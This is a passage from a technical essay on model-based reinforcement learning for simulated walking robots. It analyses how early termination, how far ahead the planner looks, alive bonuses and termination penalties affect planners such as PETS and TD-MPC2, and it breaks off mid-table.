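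Unlike Walker2D, Ant also has four legs, can stand without constantly correcting its balance, and has a termination rule that ignores tilt. It may therefore nearly always have a safe action available, however late the planner detects the danger. I expect both the longer time steps and the easier body helped, but separating their effects would take another experiment.

One test would be to cut the aware planner's horizon on Ant to 5 steps, or 0.25 seconds. If performance depends on how many seconds ahead the planner looks, it should then do about as badly on Ant as it did on Walker2D with 30 steps.

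Wang and colleagues also give no score for an unaware planner with a horizon of 100, so the longer horizon alone might have raised the Walker2D score. The two-gait example suggests it would not, but in that example the model keeps predicting full reward after the fall. The benchmark's reward for Hopper includes a penalty for a low torso, and if Walker2D's does too, that penalty alone could steer a planner that looks 0.8 seconds ahead away from collapsing.

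### The cost of a longer horizon

Surprisingly, planning further ahead lowered Ant's score, from 8,074 with a 30-step horizon to 4,340 with a 100-step horizon. Prediction errors can't be the cause, because the model was perfect. The most likely cause is that the search became harder. An Ant plan has 8 torques per step, so with the longer horizon the planner must choose 800 values instead of 240.

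Wang and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. When they kept the number of candidate plans fixed and lengthened the planning horizon, performance fell more often than it rose. They attribute this to insufficient search, because the space of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps.

In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) use a small calculation to show how severe the problem can get. An agent starts at one end of a chain of states, and the only reward is at the other end. In each state, one action moves the agent forward, and every other action sends it to an absorbing state with no reward.

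The planner has a perfect model and a perfect end-of-plan value. It draws m random sequences of n actions each and keeps the best. With A actions to choose from at each step, there are Aⁿ possible sequences, and only one of them stays on the chain. A random sequence misses it with probability 1 − 1/Aⁿ, and all m sequences miss it with that probability raised to the power m. The chance of finding the good sequence is therefore

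P = 1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)^m

With 10 actions and 1,000 samples, the formula gives:

| Depth n | Possible sequences | Chance of finding the good one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.0000001 |

At depth 3 there are as many samples as sequences, but the planner still fails more than a third of the time because some samples are duplicates. It would need 10 billion samples to have the same 0.63 chance of success at depth 10. When it fails, every candidate scores zero, so the planner has no basis for choosing among them. Chang and colleagues point out that the agent could avoid this failure by acting directly on the value function. They also think the calculation helps explain why many current planners look only about three steps ahead.

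Walking is easier than the chain in two respects. Many different torque sequences keep a robot upright, and a slightly better gait scores slightly higher, so CEM can improve a mediocre plan instead of relying on a single batch of random guesses. On the chain, a sequence with one wrong action scores no better than a sequence with ten, so CEM couldn't improve its guesses until it found the good sequence by luck.

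Applying the termination rule does make walking somewhat more like the chain, because one bad movement now loses all the reward that would have followed. Suppose a random plan has a 95% chance of staying in bounds at each step. About 21% of plans survive 30 steps, but only 0.6% survive 100. Out of 500 candidates, that is about 107 survivors at 30 steps and 3 at 100. If CEM keeps an elite of 50, every plan in it can stay in bounds at 30 steps, but at least 47 end in termination at 100 steps. CEM can still make progress by favouring the plans that last longest, but it starts from a much worse position and has more than three times as many numbers to adjust.

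The 95% is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure for Ant. Keeping the horizon at 100 and giving CEM many more candidates would test the explanation directly. If the search is the cause, the score should rise back towards 8,074 or past it.

Planning further ahead in Walker2D takes a lot of computation. To plan 1.5 seconds ahead, as the Ant planner does with 30 steps, it would need about 188 steps and 1,125 torque values per plan. Holding each action for longer would reduce that number, and current versions of Gymnasium let the user change this setting. At 0.05 seconds per action, 30 steps would cover the same 1.5 seconds. But the robot would have only a sixth as many chances to correct its balance, and for a body that is always close to falling, that loss may outweigh the benefit of planning further ahead.

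## What happens when the model is learned, and does data from beyond the boundary help?

On Ant, a planner with a perfect model did well once it stopped counting reward at termination, but a planner with a learned model did not. When Wang and colleagues applied the same rule to PETS, which plans in a model fitted to its own experience, it scored 111 on Ant, compared with 8,074 for planning in the real simulator. They also let the agent gather experience past the point where episodes normally end, so that the model would have data there, but this made no clear difference.

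### Small errors at a sharp boundary

Respecting termination makes a planner more sensitive to model error, because a small error in a predicted state can change whether the simulated episode ends. Hopper's episode ends when its torso tilt reaches 0.2 rad. Suppose a 30-step plan earns 1 point per step and the true tilt peaks at 0.15 rad on step 10. If the model overestimates that tilt by 0.06 rad (about 3°), the simulated robot crosses the limit, and a planner that respects termination cuts the plan's score from 30 to 10. A planner that ignores termination gives the plan 30 points with or without the error, because Hopper's reward doesn't depend on tilt. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* also warns that noisy termination predictions can make value estimates vary widely.

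An error of the same size in the other direction hides a fall: a true tilt of 0.22 rad is predicted as 0.16, and the plan keeps all 30 points. Hidden falls are especially harmful because the planner searches for the highest score. Suppose 100 of its 500 candidates are fast plans that would end in a fall, and the model independently has a 5% chance of missing each one. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A plan whose fall is missed looks fast and safe, so the planner will probably choose it. In practice, similar plans share their errors, which lowers the chance, but CEM also concentrates its later rounds around any mistake that scores well.

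In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) trained models of five Control Suite systems on 500 recorded episodes each and planned with CEM. For four of the systems, planning with the learned models worked almost as well as planning with the real simulator. For the fifth, a humanoid, all the learned models failed, and the planner exploited them by finding actions that made the simulated body float in midair. Control Suite episodes continue after a fall, so the recordings presumably included many fallen humanoids. If so, data from beyond the boundary did not stop the planner from exploiting the model.

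Lutter and colleagues also found that a lower average prediction error doesn't guarantee better planning. When they trained models to predict longer sequences, the error kept shrinking, but the planner's reward eventually dropped on some tasks. The average error across all states can be low even when the model makes large errors in the few states that determine whether a plan ends in a fall.

Predictions also get worse further into a plan. Remonda, Veas and Luzhnica (2021), in *Acting upon Imagination*, measured this for a PETS-style planner balancing a pole on a cart. The average error grew with the number of steps since the planner last replanned, although some predictions remained accurate after 19 steps.

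Models that work from camera images compress each image into a short code. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can share the same code. A termination rule based only on the code then can't distinguish them.

### What the training data leave out

When real episodes stop at the boundary, the agent's data include the step that crosses it but no step that starts on the other side. An aware planner ignores everything after the crossing, so the missing data matter mainly when the model fails to predict the crossing. The simulation then continues through states that the data don't cover.

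In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a model on images of a simulated car that never entered one of two forbidden regions. When they gave the model actions that would take the car into that region, it predicted images of the car jumping to a safe place instead. A termination rule applied to the final image would not have detected a failure. The walking tasks are less extreme because their data include every time the agent crossed the boundary.

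In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a video model on 200 control tasks and found that its errors concentrate in states with little data, especially near the edge of the region the agent has visited. Early termination creates such an edge at the boundary, where the planner most needs accurate predictions.

Some models do extrapolate to failures. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes a robot video model that produced realistic failures, such as stopping short of the target, after fine-tuning on successful demonstrations alone. The only evidence is sample videos, and the model may have learned about failures before fine-tuning.

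### The five schemes

Wang and colleagues tested five schemes with PETS-CEM, the version of PETS that searches with the cross-entropy method. Each agent had 200,000 steps of experience. The table gives the mean and spread over four runs:

| Scheme | Real episode | Planner | Ant | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | never terminates | ignores termination | 1,166 ± 227 | 1,125 ± 680 | −493 ± 584 |
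| B | terminates | subtracts a penalty for terminating | 82 ± 146 | 129 ± 36 | −3 ± 7 |
| C | terminates | uses zero padding | 111 ± 172 | 802 ± 195 | 291 ± 113 |
| D | terminates | ignores termination | 171 ± 177 | 702 ± 174 | −79 ± 172 |
| E | terminates, but the agent gathers data for extra steps (for example 100) | uses zero padding | 163 ± 142 | 684 ± 157 | 143 ± 151 |

The columns in the original table are in the order A, B, D, C, E, so readers can easily confuse zero padding with ignoring termination.

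Scheme A has the highest scores on two robots, but it is not a fair baseline because its episodes always last 1,000 steps and each step earns an alive bonus of 1. An Ant that only held its starting height would score about 900, so Scheme A's 1,166 is a modest result. Scheme D uses the same planning rule in episodes that can terminate, and its Ant scored 171. If that Ant also earned 1.17 points per step, its episode would have lasted about 147 steps, so the two planners could be equally good at controlling the robot.

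On Walker2D the comparison is unfair in the other direction, because the reward penalizes a low torso. A fallen robot can keep losing points until step 1,000 unless termination ends the episode. Scheme A's model also learns from different data, because its agent keeps gathering experience after a fall.

Schemes B to E all face the same terminating task, so their scores are comparable:

| Change | Ant | Hopper | Walker2D |
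|---|---|---|---|
| From ignoring termination to zero padding (D to C) | −60 ± 123 | +100 ± 131 | +370 ± 103 |
| From zero padding alone to zero padding with boundary data (C to E) | +52 ± 111 | −118 ± 125 | −148 ± 94 |
| From zero padding to a penalty (C to B) | −29 ± 113 | −673 ± 99 | −293 ± 57 |

The margins are rough standard errors, calculated as √((s₁² + s₂²)/4), where s₁ and s₂ are the spreads of the two schemes and 4 is the number of runs. A difference smaller than about twice its margin could easily be due to chance, and with so few runs, even larger differences are uncertain.

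Zero padding had a higher mean than ignoring termination on Hopper and Walker2D, but only the Walker2D difference is clear. Adding boundary data to zero padding raised the mean on Ant and lowered it on Hopper and Walker2D, but all three differences could be noise. The penalty had the lowest mean on Ant and Hopper, and was clearly worse than zero padding on Hopper and Walker2D.

Random actions earn 125 ± 145 on the terminating version of Ant, and none of the four schemes detectably improved on that, so the Ant scores don't show which scheme is best. On Walker2D, the penalty scheme scored −3, the same as random actions. On Hopper, random actions earn only 13, so even the penalty scheme learned something.

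Wang and colleagues conclude that none of their schemes for incorporating early termination succeeded. That seems right, because all twelve scores under termination are below what a robot would earn by holding its starting height for a full episode. They also argue that early termination is almost necessary to learn complex tasks such as Humanoid efficiently, and they call for more research on the problem.

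### Inconsistencies between the tables

Anyone citing these results should check which scheme a number comes from:

- One table compares perfect and learned models and has a single column for learned models with early termination. Its Ant score comes from scheme E, while its Hopper and Walker2D scores come from scheme C. These happen to be the highest scores among the termination-aware schemes for each robot.
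- The main results table uses scheme B for PETS-CEM on the terminating tasks. It therefore gives 129 for Hopper, although zero padding reached 802.
- For Walker2D without termination, the main table gives PETS-CEM a score of 260, while the table of schemes gives −493. The Ant and Hopper scores match. Both Walker2D scores have spreads above 500, so they may come from separate sets of runs.
- A table of penalties lists 1,166 as the score for a planner that ignores termination on the terminating Ant. That number belongs to scheme A, in which episodes never terminate. The score for ignoring termination when episodes do terminate is 171.

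### Why did the learned planners do so badly?

Too little experience is unlikely to be the whole explanation. With the same 200,000 steps, the model-free algorithm SAC scored 2,013 on the terminating Ant and 1,816 on Hopper, and TD3 scored 3,300 on Walker2D. Those steps were enough to learn a much better gait, although a planner may need more to model the dynamics well.

Wang and colleagues also ran PETS-CEM for a million steps on the versions without termination. Its score rose from 1,166 to 1,675 on Ant but fell from 1,125 to 288 on Hopper. They found that PETS levelled off after about 400,000 steps, far below what planning with the real simulator achieves, a general problem they call the dynamics bottleneck.

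These longer runs had no termination, so the agent could gather data beyond the boundary. On Ant, it still earned only 14% of the score achieved with a perfect model. Most of Ant's shortfall therefore seems to have a cause other than missing boundary data.

The likely causes differ between the robots. On Ant, model error is the most likely cause of the learned planner's failure. The horizon wasn't too short, since 30 steps were enough when the model was perfect.

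The Walker2D results are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues don't state which horizon they used for the schemes. With a perfect model, zero padding scored 105 at 30 steps and 6,310 at 100. With the learned model, it scored 291. If the planner looked 100 steps ahead, as they recommend for PETS on this robot, the learned model caused most of the drop. If it looked only 30 steps ahead, the short horizon alone could explain the low score.

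On Hopper, zero padding scored 802 with the learned model. With a perfect model, it scored 818 when planning 100 steps ahead and 261 when planning 30 steps ahead. This suggests that the planner with the learned model used a long horizon and that model error lowered its score only slightly. The planner that ignored termination scored 702 with the learned model. If it too planned 100 steps ahead, the longer horizon may have helped more on Hopper than the termination rule did. Hopper's penalty for a low torso may also have helped this planner avoid falls.

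### Why might extra steps after a fall not help?

Boundary data mostly describe what happens after termination, which a zero-padding planner ignores. They could still help indirectly, because data on both sides of the boundary may improve the model's predictions near it. A planner that ignores termination should benefit more, since its scores depend directly on the model's predictions of what happens after a fall. Wang and colleagues did not test boundary data with such a planner.

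The extra steps may also crowd out more useful data. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether these steps count towards the 200,000. If they do, an agent that falls after 150 steps and continues for another 100 collects 40% of its data beyond the boundary. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to imitate recorded movements, gives this crowding as a reason to end episodes early. Without termination, characters struggling on the ground dominate the early data, and much of the network's capacity goes to them. Similarly, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldGuide*, include a robot arm's failed attempts in the training data but cut off the repeated grasps that follow a failure.

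Data gathered after a fall also don't show which action would have prevented it. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took successful robot-arm demonstrations, altered the actions from a chosen moment onward by varying amounts, and ran each altered sequence to see whether it failed. The resulting data show how different actions from the same starting point lead to different outcomes.

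Xu and colleagues give a short proof that if the training data contain only one action for each situation, a model can fit every outcome while ignoring the action. Such a model is useless for planning, because a planner has to compare different actions in the same situation.

They then compared 140 failures made by altering demonstrations with 140 ordinary failures of the robot's policy, keeping the successful examples and the amount of training the same. The model predicts a value for each action sequence, and a good model should give successful sequences higher values than failing ones. The average gap between successful and failing sequences was 0.124 after training on altered demonstrations, 0.014 after training on ordinary failures, and 0.003 after training on neither. The two sets of failures also differed in type and timing, so the shared starting points may not account for the whole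 effect.

But better predictions did not lead to better control. Xu and colleagues found no statistically significant benefit from using the model to choose among several candidate plans. In another experiment, training on failed grasps reduced a robot's success at opening a drawer from 28 out of 30 attempts to 17.

### The cost of failures on a real robot

Collecting boundary data on a real robot means keeping its motors running during and after a fall. A hundred extra steps last 0.8 seconds on Hopper and 5 seconds on Ant. If scheme E's Hopper earned at least 1 point per step, its score of 684 means its episodes lasted at most 684 steps. At that rate it would fall at least 290 times in 200,000 steps, and probably more often early in training. With early termination, an operator could catch the robot or cut its power at a tilt of 11°. Scheme E would require letting it fall, which defeats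 one purpose of ending episodes early.

Later projects have used far fewer real failures, mostly from robot arms, where a failure usually means a dropped or displaced object. Liu and colleagues used 60 failed attempts alongside 300 expert demonstrations. Xu and colleagues trained a model on 90 failed attempts with a real arm. Across two tests, their model's predictions resembled success for 10 of 30 failing action sequences. A model trained for just as long on only successful demonstrations did so for 27 of 30.

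Another option is to have the robot avoid situations that the model can't predict reliably. Seo and colleagues built a filter that checks each action before the robot carries it out. It blocks an action if the model predicts a failure or if several networks disagree about what will happen. They tested it on a simulated arm pulling a block from a stack:

| Filter | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
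| None | 41% | 1% |
| Trained with failures, ignores disagreement | 30% | 1% |
| Trained only on successes, uses disagreement | 28% | 1% |
| Trained with failures, uses disagreement | 20% | 8% |

Failure data and disagreement were about equally useful alone and worked best together, though the combined filter made the robot more hesitant. The method was also used on a real arm playing Jenga, where 90 of the 720 training runs were failures. PETS already has an ensemble of networks, so its planner could apply a similar test and stop counting reward when the networks disagree.

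Simulation can supply failures without damaging anything. In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated about 62,000 simulated grasps by shifting, rotating or mistiming successful ones. Training on a selection of these, with extra training signals from the simulator, reduced one model's error in predicting object motion by 28% and slightly improved its predictions of real failure videos. Results varied between models, and the error of one, DreamDojo, rose from 9.6 to 11.6. Zhao and colleagues measured predictions but did not test planning.

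Failed attempts can also improve a policy that trains inside the model. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) added 8,000 failed attempts to the data for a pushing task. This made the model less likely to falsely predict success, and the policy's best success rate rose from 20.5% to 22.5%.

Hansen and Wang come closest to testing targeted data with a planner. They adapted their model to ten new tasks using 50 episodes per task, then planned with CEM over 32 steps. On a scale from 0 to 1, the planner scored 0.276 before adaptation. Data from random actions lowered the score to 0.228, while data from situations where the model seemed unreliable raised it to 0.325. Expert demonstrations and human play each raised it to 0.362. A planner may benefit most from data about the states it needs to pass through, which are not always the states where the model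 is worst. Because the scores are averaged over varied tasks, they don't show whether the planner became any better at avoiding falls.

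## Do alive bonuses and termination penalties make a planner careful?

An alive bonus or a termination penalty can make a planner prefer a safe gait to a fast one that ends in a fall. A constant bonus or a one-off penalty does this only if the planner applies the termination rule, the fall lies within its planning horizon and the model predicts the fall. If the bonus is too small to offset negative ordinary rewards, the best plan may be to fall quickly, while a very large penalty may make it best to stand still.

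### What a bonus adds to each plan

If the designer adds a constant bonus b to the reward for every step, a planner that ignores termination counts it at all H simulated steps of every plan, including those after a fall. Every plan's score rises by bH, so the ranking stays the same however large the bonus is.

A planner that accounts for termination counts the bonus b only up to the fall. With H = 30, the safe gait from the earlier example scores 30 + 30b, and the fast gait, which falls after 20 steps, scores 60 + 20b. The safe gait scores higher when b is above 3. The designer could instead subtract a single penalty P from any plan that terminates. The safe gait would then score 30 and the fast gait 60 − P, so the safe gait would score higher when P is above 30.

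With an alive bonus, the fast gait loses b(H − k) points if it leads to a fall after k steps, so a late fall lowers the return only slightly. A termination penalty subtracts the same amount whenever the fall happens.

| Fast gait falls after | Bonus per step must exceed | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 1 | 15 |
| 20 steps | 3 | 30 |
| 25 steps | 9 | 45 |
| 29 steps | 57 | 57 |

A bonus has the least effect at the end of the plan, which is where an approaching fall first appears. A penalty of 60 is enough to make the planner reject any plan that includes a fall within its 30 steps, because the fast gait earns at most 2 points per step more than the safe one. Neither the bonus nor the penalty affects falls after step 30, because the plan ends there.

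### Bonuses that depend on height

A planner that ignores termination can respond to a bonus that stops when the robot falls. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the Humanoid earns 5 points per step only while its torso is between 1 and 2 metres high, so a simulated robot on the ground no longer earns them.

In the two-gait example with a height-dependent bonus h, an unaware planner scores the safe gait at 30 + 30h and the fast one at 90 + 20h. It chooses the safe gait once h is above 6, twice the threshold for an aware planner, because the bonus also has to outweigh the phantom reward. At h = 5, the unaware planner still chooses the fast gait (190 to 180), while the aware planner chooses the safe one (180 to 160).

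The benchmark's alive bonus is also small compared with its reward for speed. The Humanoid earns 50/3 points per step for each metre per second, so the 5-point bonus is worth the same as moving 0.3 m/s faster. When episodes never terminated, a planner with perfect dynamics scored 45,980 on SlimHumanoid, which has the same bonus. That is about 46 points per step, of which at most 5 can come from the bonus.

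When episodes could terminate, the score was 1,243. The planner presumably ignored termination here, as it did in the main results for the other walking tasks. Its episodes would have lasted about 27 steps if it earned 46 points per step from the start, or about 250 steps if it earned little more than the bonus. Either way, the bonus did not keep the robot in bounds for long.

### When falling is the better plan

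Under zero padding, falling lowers the robot's score if it would otherwise have earned positive rewards and raises it if those rewards would have been negative. Suppose every available plan loses 1 point per step. Staying up for 30 steps scores −30 and falling after 5 steps scores −5, so a planner that accounts for termination falls as soon as it can. An alive bonus of more than 1 point per step makes each step's reward positive, so the planner stays up as long as it can.

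The benchmark's Hopper reward shows how close a real task can come to this. At each step, Hopper earns its forward speed plus the alive bonus of 1, and loses 0.1 times the sum of its squared torques plus the height penalty of 3(z − 1.3)². A motionless Hopper that uses no torque earns:

| Torso height | Reward without the bonus | Reward with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 m | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 m, where the episode ends | −1.08 | −0.08 |

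Without the bonus, standing still earns zero reward at a height of 1.3 m and negative reward at every other height. With the bonus, the reward is positive at heights down to about 0.72 m. The bonus therefore removes most of a termination-aware planner's incentive to end the episode, although a Hopper that is crouching, moving backwards or straining its motors can still lose points at each step.

Ant is safer in this respect. Its target height is 0.57 m, and within the standard limits of 0.2 to 1 m the height penalty never exceeds 0.56, so the alive bonus always outweighs it.

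*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) shows how the same effect can mislead a search. It plots how the total cost of a movement changes with the controller's settings. The main test is balancing a pendulum upright, where the cost of each step is the squared angle from upright plus the squared torque. The simplest controller has one setting, θ, and applies a torque of θ times the angle.

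The best value of θ is about −0.1, which pushes the pendulum back towards upright. There is also a local optimum near θ = 0, which is better than nearby values but worse than −0.1. At that setting the pendulum hangs down to save effort, much like a walking robot that lies on the ground.

Hämäläinen and colleagues then ended the episode whenever the pendulum leaned more than 2 radians (about 115°). When each step earned a positive reward, termination removed the false optimum, because a hanging pendulum could no longer collect reward. When each step had a cost, termination created a new false optimum at θ = 0.5, where the controller pushes the pendulum over so that the costs stop sooner. Adding an alive bonus or a termination penalty largely fixed the problem.

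They found a similar pattern when they optimised the sequence of torques directly, as an MPC planner does. They also tested a simulated humanoid, ending the episode when any part other than its feet touched the ground. Termination again removed false optima and made the landscape smoother. But each plot shows only a two-dimensional slice of a problem with at least 585 variables, so a smooth plot doesn't rule out false optima elsewhere.

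By default, they suggest combining termination with rewards that are never negative. A designer can turn a cost c into a reward between 0 and 1 by using e^(−c), and then has no bonus to tune. However, the search converged more slowly on the pendulum with these rewards than with costs.

The sign of the reward can also bias an agent that learns the reward from expert demonstrations. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tasks designed to detect this. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until the 10-step limit or leave early for a terminal state. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so the agent should stay until the limit in the first task and leave early in the second.

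Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL, an algorithm that learns to imitate an expert. Two matched the expert when the right choice was to continue the episode, but did worse than random when the right choice was to end it. The third did the opposite. They explain that many implementations wrongly give terminal states a value of zero, so the agent prolongs the episode if its learned rewards are positive and cuts it short if they are negative. On a walking task, an implementation like the first two could look good at balancing simply because it favours long episodes.

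Designers of real robots still face this problem. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) describe a subtler version of it. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm under lunar gravity. Their method converts each violation of a safety limit into a probability δ of termination and multiplies the step's whole reward by 1 − δ.

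Suppose a violent movement earns 1 point for the task and loses 3 for using too much power, for a total of −2. If it also breaks a torque limit and δ rises to 0.5, the total improves to −1. At δ = 1 the total is 0, so the robot loses less by breaking the limit. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoid this by making every term positive. They award fewer points as power use grows, instead of subtracting points for it.

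Constant bonuses are also still used. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, includes such a bonus to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive.

### Does a larger penalty help on Ant?

Wang and colleagues varied the size of the alive bonus, or equivalently the termination penalty, that the planner used on Ant. The real episodes could terminate in every case:

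| Size | CEM, perfect model | Random shooting, perfect model | PETS, learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8,074 ± 210 | 2,084 ± 537 | 82 ± 146 |
| 2 times | 1,941 ± 2,052 | 2,474 ± 636 | 196 ± 177 |
| 5 times | 8,092 ± 183 | 2,591 ± 448 | 181 ± 143 |
| 10 times | 7,969 ± 180 | 2,541 ± 828 | 206 ± 186 |
| 20 times | 7,970 ± 182 | 2,716 ± 763 | 205 ± 203 |
| 30 times | 7,602 ± 1,141 | 2,729 ± 856 | 188 ± 131 |

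For CEM with a perfect model, the size of the penalty made no clear difference apart from one odd result. Even the drop at 30 times the normal size is within the noise. This fits the algebra, since once the penalty is large enough to rule out falls, increasing it has no further effect as long as some plans stay in bounds.

The score of 1,941 at twice the normal penalty doesn't fit any simple effect of the penalty, because the scores at the next smaller and larger penalties are above 8,000. If the spread is the standard deviation over four runs, no run scored above about 5,500, so all four did much worse than usual and one unlucky run can't explain the result. A faulty setting or an error in recording the results seems more likely than a penalty that harms the planner only at that size.

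Random shooting did about equally well at every penalty size. It scored 2,519 when it ignored termination and 2,709 when episodes never terminated. Its Ant moved much more slowly and apparently seldom left the permitted range, so the penalty rarely applied.

At every penalty size, PETS scored no higher than random actions could. (The comparable score for ignoring termination is 171. The 1,166 in the original table comes from a run without termination.) A larger penalty can't help if the model misses falls, because the planner subtracts nothing from a dangerous plan that the model predicts will stay in bounds. If the model predicts that every plan falls, the planner subtracts the same amount from all of them, so the penalty no longer affects the choice.

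The sweep's "ten times" also can't be converted into points and compared with the thresholds above, because the normal PETS score comes from scheme B, which already includes a penalty, and Wang and colleagues don't give the size of that penalty.

### How large must the penalty be?

Thomas and colleagues derive a penalty size that guarantees safe choices under certain assumptions. In their version of the task, a robot that enters a forbidden state stays there and receives −C at every later step. With a discount factor γ, this equals a single penalty of C / (1 − γ) when the robot enters that state.

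Let r_max and r_min be the highest and lowest ordinary rewards per step. As before, H* is the longest a robot can last in an irrecoverable state. The argument compares the best outcome of an unsafe action with the worst outcome of a safe one:

1. An unsafe action leads to a violation within H* steps. At best, the robot earns r_max until then and −C from then on, which is worth (r_max(1 − γ^H*) − Cγ^H*) / (1 − γ).
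2. After a safe action, the robot can stay safe forever. At worst, it earns r_min at every step, which is worth r_min / (1 − γ).
3. The safe action is always better if the second amount is larger than the first. Rearranging gives

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

To check the condition on the two gaits, suppose the robot can't switch back once it starts the fast gait, so that r_max = 3, r_min = 1 and H* = 20. At γ = 0.95, C must be above 2.58. The fast gait was the better choice under zero padding at this discount factor, so the planner does need a penalty. At γ = 0.99, the threshold is −0.55, so zero padding is enough.

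The required penalty C grows quickly with H* because discounting shrinks penalties that come later. If rewards range from 0 to 3 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.32 when a robot that can no longer avoid falling does so within 10 steps, 5.2 when it takes up to 100, and 58 when it takes up to 300.

The guarantee applies to an agent that finds the best behaviour over an unlimited future. It doesn't cover a planner that looks 30 steps ahead and adds no end-of-plan value, because a fall at step 31 doesn't lower the plan's score, whatever the value of C.

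The proof also assumes that the dynamics are deterministic. If they are random, even a careful robot sometimes falls, so a larger penalty lowers the value of safe actions too. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to this case, in which a safe action leads to a fall with probability below p and an unsafe one leads to a fall within H steps with probability at least q. Their algebra works only if qγ^H is greater than p, but they also state that q can't exceed p, so no penalty meets the condition as written.

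Their algorithm, SMBPO, estimates r_max and r_min from experience and updates C after every episode. They tested it on Hopper, Ant, Humanoid and a version of HalfCheetah in which the robot's head must not touch the ground. They left the alive bonus out of the reward because it would already have encouraged the robot to stay safe.

SMBPO matched or exceeded the returns of four model-free safety methods with a fraction of their violations. The same algorithm with C = 0 learned about as efficiently but violated the limits more often. The penalty therefore reduced falls but did not eliminate them. This is better evidence for penalties than the Ant sweep with PETS, but it comes from a trained policy, not a planner that searches at every step.

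### What happens when the penalty is too large?

With a perfect model, a planner can usually avoid even a huge penalty without giving up much speed. A learned model makes this harder because it sometimes predicts falls that wouldn't happen.

Suppose the robot can also stand still, which scores 0 and for which the model never predicts a fall. The model correctly predicts that the robot will fall after 20 steps of the fast gait. It also wrongly predicts a fall at the very end of a fraction e of its simulations of the safe gait. With H = 30, the average scores are 0 for standing still, 30 − eP for the safe gait and 60 − P for the fast one.

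| False alarms for the safe gait | Penalties that make the planner choose it |
|---|---|
| 0% | above 30 |
| 10% | between 33 and 300 |
| 30% | between 43 and 100 |
| 50% or more | none |

The planner runs and falls below this range, and does not walk above it. The Ant sweep with a perfect model shows no clear sign of excessive caution even at 30 times the normal size, possibly because a perfect model of a predictable simulator does not predict terminations that would not happen.

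The clearest evidence of excessive caution comes from agents that train a policy. When Thomas and colleagues fixed C by hand, larger values led to fewer violations but slower gains in reward. Their theory also calls for the agent to assume the worst outcome that any of its models predicts, but they used the average because assuming the worst was too conservative and hampered exploration.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) reports a similar trade-off on HalfCheetah. A backup controller took over when the agent was about to do something risky, and the agent received a penalty each time. Larger penalties made the final policy safer but lowered its return. The penalty needed also depended on the rule for taking over. With an MPC-based rule, any penalty above zero was enough, while two simpler rules needed a fairly large one.

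In *ROSARL* (2023), an agent crosses a grid that contains lava. Small penalties for entering the lava produced unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. When the agent's moves sometimes slipped at random, it needed a larger penalty, yet it still failed more often.

An agent can also avoid failure by giving up on the task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated lunar lander with a supervisor that stopped the episode if the lander descended too fast near the ground. A method that learned only to avoid these stops kept the lander away from the ground altogether.

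Pronovost and colleagues also found that termination can have this effect without any explicit penalty. They started from a policy that already had some skill at landing, treated each stop as a termination and added no reward or penalty of their own. The policy should have stayed as it was, but it learned to avoid being stopped above all else, and its success rate collapsed. They explain that ending the episode removes all the future reward the agent expects, and this loss outweighs everything else. They solved the problem by treating each stop as a truncation.

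A short-horizon planner has nearly the opposite problem. At H = 30, it can lose at most the reward from the rest of a 30-step plan when an episode terminates, so it may need an explicit penalty even when a policy optimized for long-term reward does not. A penalty that suits one may therefore be wrong for the other.

Some methods adjust the penalty during training. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) penalizes actions more heavily where the model has little data. A fixed scale could make the penalty too small to ensure safety, or so large that it discouraged exploration and made training unstable, so the method updates the scale according to the gap between the policy's actual safety cost and the permitted limit. A planner could adjust its termination penalty in the same way, using the number of real falls, but this would work only if a suitable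 penalty existed. In the example above, no penalty is suitable once the false-alarm rate reaches 50%, and only a better model would help.

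## Do termination prediction and a learned value function solve the problem?

A learned value function can lower a plan's score for a fall that the planner hasn't simulated. Current planners rely on such a function, and some also predict termination. In a 2026 comparison, four planners with both features still did badly on Hopper and Humanoid. A fifth, MRS.Q, did well on both tasks, largely because its designers made its value estimates more cautious.

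### What the end-of-plan value adds

TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead and scores each plan as

J = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q(ŝ₃, π(ŝ₃))

The first three terms are predicted rewards. In the last term, π is the policy, a neural network that picks an action without a search. Q is the value function, which estimates the return from taking an action in a state and then following the policy. The policy also generates 24 of the 512 candidate plans, which gives the search a better start than random actions would.

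With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, the three predicted rewards add up to 2.97. A robot that never falls has a return of 100, so the other 97 points must come from Q. Three steps on Hopper last 0.024 seconds. If the planner simulated three steps without adding Q at the end, it would almost never predict a fall early enough to prevent it.

A correct value function reflects falls well beyond the end of the plan:

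| The robot will fall after | Correct value | Loss compared with never falling |
|---|---|---|
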